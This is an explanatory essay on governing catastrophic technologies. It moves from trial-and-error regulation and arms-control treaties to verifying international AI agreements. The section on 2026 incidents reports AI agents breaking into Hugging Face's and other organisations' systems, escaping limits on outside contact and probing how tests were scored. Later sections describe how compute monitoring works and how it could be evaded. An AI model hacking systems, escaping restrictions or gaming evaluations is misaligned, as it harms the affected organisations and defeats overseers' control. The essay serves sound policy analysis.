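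In 1954, for example, two British Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and designers everywhere then built stronger cabins. A rule that grounded jets until somebody proved them safe might have saved those passengers, but engineers would have learned more slowly, and people would have kept travelling in more dangerous ways.

Wildavsky also argued that money spent on a predicted danger can't be spent on an unexpected one. He preferred general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which people can use in any emergency. A hospital with empty beds can treat the victims of a fire, a flood or a new virus. He accepted that planning ahead works better when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

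The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that trial and error is suitable only if people have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise and correct them immediately. He thought nuclear power did not meet these conditions. Wildavsky replied that people who must know how something will turn out before they try it cannot do anything.

That reply is strong for most technologies, including the Comet, but it fails if the first serious error is irreversible, because people cannot then use what they learned. Wiener gave the same reason for taking precautions against rare catastrophes. If a mirror bacterium became established in soil around the world, people would learn from the mistake, but they could not withdraw the bacterium as airlines withdrew the Comet.

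Trial and error can protect people from such a danger only when a small accident comes first. Suppose that a technology has a 9 per cent chance each year of causing a warning accident and a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The warning then comes first about 90 per cent of the time. If states take eight years to respond, and their new law removes the danger completely, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 83 per cent (0.9 × 0.99^8). If they take six months, it is nearly 90 per cent. Faster lawmaking cannot raise it above 90 per cent, because in the remaining cases the catastrophe comes without warning.

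Governments could improve these odds by limiting the technology in advance. They could also look for smaller signs of danger, for instance by requiring laboratories to report near misses.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies received several warnings in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. As with Chernobyl, the public first heard about the accident from outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, another developer, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests dating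 back to April.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities | Each company, by its own choice |
| 25 September | The United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing incidents | Nobody |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a further incident, and reportedly shelved a release planned for October | OpenAI, by its own choice |
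| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Nobody, since the accord is voluntary |

In one respect, this is how gradualists expect people to learn. The warnings came while people could still stop the agents, and companies responded by giving up valuable training time. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, also predict that most failures will appear while they are small.

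But the companies' first corrections were not enough. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, an agent in training again got past restrictions on its contact with the outside world. OpenAI's second response was stronger than its first, but nothing obliged its competitors to do the same.

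None of the responses in the table created a binding rule for states. That is only weak evidence that they never will, because the *Torrey Canyon* conventions took more than two and a half years to negotiate. Even the treaties that followed Chernobyl took five months, and five months after the July attack would be December. The US-China channel most closely resembles the duty to report nuclear accidents, but it imposes no duty. The two governments planned their next exchange by November.

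Governments were already preparing some binding AI laws on a separate timetable. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators completed before the Hugging Face attack, requires developers of advanced AI to register from November 2026 and takes full effect in January. The European Union, by contrast, delayed its main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, through a law that took effect on 27 July. Legislators had negotiated the delay before the attack, and it went ahead anyway.

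Political interest in earlier warnings about AI has also faded. Chesterman recalls that governments set up AI safety institutes after a 2023 summit in Britain. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and many attendees thought the 2025 summit was more like a trade show. In 2026, worries about cyberattacks renewed the American government's interest, and it arranged to examine advanced models before their release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government keeps its tests secret.

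The most likely next step is probably a common system for reporting incidents. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva, and concluded that reporting is one of the easiest areas for cooperation because states would not have to share sensitive technical details. Such a system would also have the nuclear notification treaty's weakness. Other countries could learn through it that agents had escaped, but it would not stop a company from running them.

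People would also have to interpret what they learned from a reporting system. METR thought the agents in July were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and OpenAI was able to contain them. That is reassuring about those agents, but weak evidence about more capable ones. If more capable agents fail differently, regulators who prepared for a repeat of July could be unprepared, like doctors who prepared for another SARS and then faced a different disease.

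## Whether binding agreements form and hold

Governments can receive a warning in time and still fail to act on it together. Each has to believe that the others will join an agreement and keep it, and each would like the others to bear the burden. So even if the world needs strong governance, governments may fail to establish it, or what they establish may not work.

### Cooperating to avoid a catastrophe

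Fear of a shared disaster can keep a group cooperating if its members know at what point the disaster begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found this in a game that 400 German students played in groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost a further sum, usually €15. The students first proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges. They then contributed without seeing what the others gave. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised wheel set it afterwards.

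| Threshold | Loss for each player | Average chips in the pool | Groups that avoided the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, a student would lose money by cheating. If each gave 15 chips, the group reached 150 and each spent €6. A student who gave nothing would save that €6 but lose €0.75 because the pool was smaller and €15 because of the catastrophe.

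When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip raised the chance of safety by at most one percentage point. Once the group had bought its 100 cheap chips, each further chip cost €1 but was worth only €0.20 to the student who bought it, €0.15 from the improved chance of safety and €0.05 from the pool. The ten students together gained €2 from each such chip, so buying one made the group better off but the buyer worse off, which economists call a prisoners' dilemma.

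When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged.

In theory, cooperation pays as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of a chip. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than this. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe for certain, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. With a threshold between 140 and 160, every group failed. The 2014 paper reports on 500 students, but 200 of them are probably the same students as in 2012, because the results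 for the known threshold and the widest range match.

Knowing that a threshold exists may still help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that in later experiments, groups cooperated more when there was an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold, though often not enough to avoid disaster.

### From students to states

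The students were anonymous, had equal stakes of €31 and played once for real money. States are unequal, but they deal with one another for decades and can punish a cheat through trade or diplomacy, so they might cooperate where the students failed. But the students knew that the catastrophe was real, and everyone's contributions became public at the end, whereas a government may doubt the danger and hide what it is doing.

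Nobody knows what level of ability would make advanced AI dangerous. Negotiators could set a limit on computing power, which would give everyone a clear rule to follow. But crossing that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so fear alone would not make states respect it.

The students cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be, but this does not show that disagreement about the severity of a danger is harmless, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With a threshold of 150, the loss had to be only €5.25 (the €6 saved by giving nothing, minus €0.75). However, a student who thought the €15 loss had less than a 35 per cent chance of being real would have done better to give nothing. Scientists disagree about AI in this more basic way, since some doubt that any catastrophe is coming.

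Even a known threshold leaves a group vulnerable to one unreliable member. Each of the two failures in the first version of the game happened because one student gave far less than pledged. These were two of the 200 students who knew the threshold. If states were equally reliable, the chance that all 195 would keep an agreement would be about 14 per cent, calculated as in the earlier example.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that climate negotiators should change countries' incentives instead of relying on fear. Negotiators could restrict trade with countries that don't join, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did, or choose technical standards that become more attractive as more countries adopt them. The MARPOL treaty on oil pollution set such a standard for tankers, since an owner has more reason to buy a compliant ship when more ports require one.

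### What existing treaties have achieved

Outside the laboratory, the best-known attempt to measure the effects of treaties is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of earlier statistical studies of treaties among more than two countries. Steven Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

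*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but finds no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties were followed by worse outcomes. Countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, tended to have more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them.

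A finding of no significant effect does not prove that the treaties had no effect. Some may have had too few good studies to show a benefit, and an average across a whole subject area can hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol. The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence.

The team then compared treaties outside trade and finance by their design. Only enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, made a measurable difference. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. The team had listed this comparison in its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, before seeing the results. But states choose which treaties carry penalties. They may accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, which would make penalties look more effective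 than they are.

Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because members can enforce them by reciprocity. If one country raises its tariffs, another can raise its own in return. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that disarmament is different because every state has an interest in whether any one state complies, so disarmament treaties rely on independent inspection.

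The finding on enforcement supports advocates of binding institutions, but two other findings are less favorable to them. Treaties had smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators had weakened the text to satisfy everyone. Effects were also largest around signature and had disappeared by the time a treaty came into force. Gradualists could take this timing as a sign that the negotiations themselves influence governments, though the influence seems not to last.

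### Judging a treaty when nothing has happened

This method works badly for treaties against rare disasters. Most years pass without a disaster whether or not the treaty works, so a treaty could prevent a great deal of harm and still look ineffective in a statistical review. Suppose a treaty cuts the yearly risk of a global catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe would rise from 61 per cent to 95 per cent. Someone who began with even odds that the treaty worked would be only 61 per cent confident after fifty years without one.

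Researchers can instead study something that happens more often, such as governments trying to obtain a weapon. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant link. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because there are few cases and governments hide their programmes, but most of all because states choose whether to join. A government that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by signing, so its good behaviour afterwards doesn't show whether the treaty had any effect.

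Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016 by comparing treaty members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14 per cent. Governments' concealed intentions may still explain some of the difference, though the think tank CSIS notes that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the result. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a companion article from CSIS, concludes that the treaty has probably restrained proliferation.

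If the estimate is right, the NPT cuts a state's risk of starting a nuclear weapons programme by about five-sixths. That is excellent for a treaty, but it would not be enough for a danger that a single state could cause. Across 20 states with the estimated risks, the treaty would reduce the chance that at least one starts a programme in a given year from 75 per cent to 20 per cent.

### Weapons bans with and without inspectors

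The history of weapons agreements gives a more detailed picture of how states cheat and what inspectors can find.

| Agreement | How anyone checks compliance | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspectors; a state may complain to the Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declarations and regular inspections, with inspections of suspected sites on request | Inspectors verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but Syria kept using chemical weapons |
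| Nuclear safeguards before 1997 | Inspections mainly of nuclear material that states declared | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme |
| Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards (1997) | Wider declarations, access to more sites and environmental samples | Harder to evade, but voluntary |

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositary governments. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments had long been suspicious, but they learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Complaining to the Security Council would have achieved little, because the Soviet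 Union could veto any action.

States spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets and its own biodefence work. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), the AI researcher Mark Daley adds that the technology made agreement harder. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a great deal of legitimate industry. Prospects for agreement have not improved much. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) finds that the convention could already support a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but that states are unlikely to reach consensus on that interpretation.

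The **Chemical Weapons Convention**, which took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, is a large success for disarmament by treaty. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that all of it had been destroyed.

Inspectors have found it harder to rule out undeclared chemical weapons than to confirm that declared ones were destroyed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The other parties imposed only a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile by 2017, but the following year Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, England,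 which Russia denied. The convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

**Nuclear safeguards** failed in a similar way in Iraq. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, and did some of the work in other buildings at a site the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

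States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities, and inspectors can visit more places and take samples that may reveal secret work. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but nobody can make the others do so. Iran agreed to apply the protocol under a 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021.

Gradualists can point out that safeguards improved after a failure, as they expect law to do. But states had time to improve them because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. It took a war to expose the programme, and states then took six years to agree on the protocol.

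### What inspectors learn besides compliance

States often refuse inspections even when they have no forbidden weapons, because inspectors may also learn secrets the state is legally allowed to keep. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason arms control agreements are rare. An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns in a war.

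Their model shows how much monitoring the first condition requires. Suppose that a state trying secretly to arm succeeds in each period with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Let k be the cost of trying, S the benefit of the agreement that the other side can offer as a reward, and G the state's gain from arming compared with being caught and punished. If the state values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, it will comply only if

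[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

If λ is 10 per cent, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 50, the agreement can deter cheating when the chance of detection is at least one in three. If G rises above 110, even certain detection is not enough, because the small chance of success is worth more than the reward. Inspection alone could not sustain an agreement to forgo a weapon that valuable, so the parties would have to find a larger reward.

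The second condition explains much of why inspections failed in Iraq after 1991. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. He had ended his weapons programmes, but the obstruction left other governments unsure of this, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 invasion. Inspections can therefore fail even when the inspected state has disarmed.

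Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared exposing their weaknesses. Limits on battleships were more successful because spies could verify them without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how to verify it. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides did not reach a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year allowed underground tests to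 continue.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Even agreements with good inspections depend on relations between the parties. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Governments had already abandoned earlier treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

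New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit. Both governments have decades of experience in verifying such limits, so better inspection technology would not have solved this problem.

The NPT has lasted longer, but it began under conditions that do not yet exist for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. On this view, a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and why restraint would benefit them. Others note that governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy between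 1944 and 1951, when the bomb was a recent shock. A shock may therefore make ambitious proposals possible for a while, but the proposals for international control failed.

### What monitors could see of AI

Most proposals for AI agreements focus on monitoring computing power, because the chips and electricity for a large training run are easier to observe than software. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. The most capable models of the time took months to train, which would give monitors a chance to act before a model was finished.

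*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check one another's large AI projects in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. If the six methods were fully independent and each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a secret project, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.6^6). However, a government that controls the chips, the building and the staff might defeat several methods at once, so the true chance could be much lower.

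Monitors also have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, since both can use the same chips. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow limits on how quickly chips exchange data. Large training runs need thousands of chips to communicate constantly, while a chatbot answering separate questions needs much less communication between chips. Inspectors outside a data centre could look for clues in its electricity use, heat and network traffic.

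| What monitors could check | What it might reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, heat and satellite images | A very large data centre | Spread the work over many ordinary-looking sites |
| A register of advanced chips | Missing or diverted chips | Use chips made or smuggled before the register began |
| Limits on data exchange between chips | Chips rewired for large-scale training | Develop training methods that need less communication |
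| Records from chips or attached devices | An undeclared training run | Tamper with the equipment |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A secret project | Threaten or isolate the staff |

### What a state could hide

Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but not what the computers inside are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that monitors would struggle to find secret data centres and should track the chips instead. Starting early would help, because chips sold before a register exists are harder to account for later.

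A developer could also stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a training run one-eighth the size of the original limit would produce the same ability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting more companies. Models can also solve harder problems without a new training run by using more computation on each one. Daley therefore regards training runs as a useful near-term warning sign but not a permanent measure of what AI can do.

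Monitors could use AI to find suspicious patterns in chip records, but violators could use it to disguise them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI system could not defeat. No earlier arms control agreement had to account for the possibility that the restricted technology would help violators break the agreement.

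The trade-off between transparency and security could also be severe. The same data centre may train a commercial chatbot, analyse intelligence and run military programmes. Records that show whether a company exceeded the limit could reveal how fast its research is going or how much computing power its government could mobilise in a crisis. Daley expects these problems to reinforce one another. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

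### What nobody has tested

Engineers hope to reduce this conflict with cryptography that could prove a chip followed a rule without revealing what it computed. Daley describes recent work that measured and reduced leaks of this information in six limited verification tasks. No one yet knows whether the same approach would protect a whole monitoring system from a hostile government. Brundage thinks states will need significant research progress before they can verify compliance with confidence.

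An agreement would also require fast detection and response, which are untested. Inspectors who find a secret chemical stockpile can still destroy it, but if monitors discover a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they may have nothing left to stop. Monitors would have to detect the run while it was under way, and states would need to have agreed in advance how to respond.

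Daley considers a less ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other but not limit them. Each could then continue its research without fearing a complete surprise. Neither would want this if it expected a small lead to give it a lasting monopoly, because warning its rival would mean giving up that monopoly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, G would be too large. The channel for discussing AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 requires much less than Daley's agreement, since neither has to declare its training runs or admit monitors.

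States could start testing verification equipment before they agree on any limits. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent about two decades developing ways to detect nuclear explosions, which negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley wants AI companies, chip makers and government agencies to run similar trials in much shorter cycles, with some teams trying to cheat and others trying to catch them. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging about the science than about the politics. The detection network has picked up every North Korean nuclear test, but the treaty has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.
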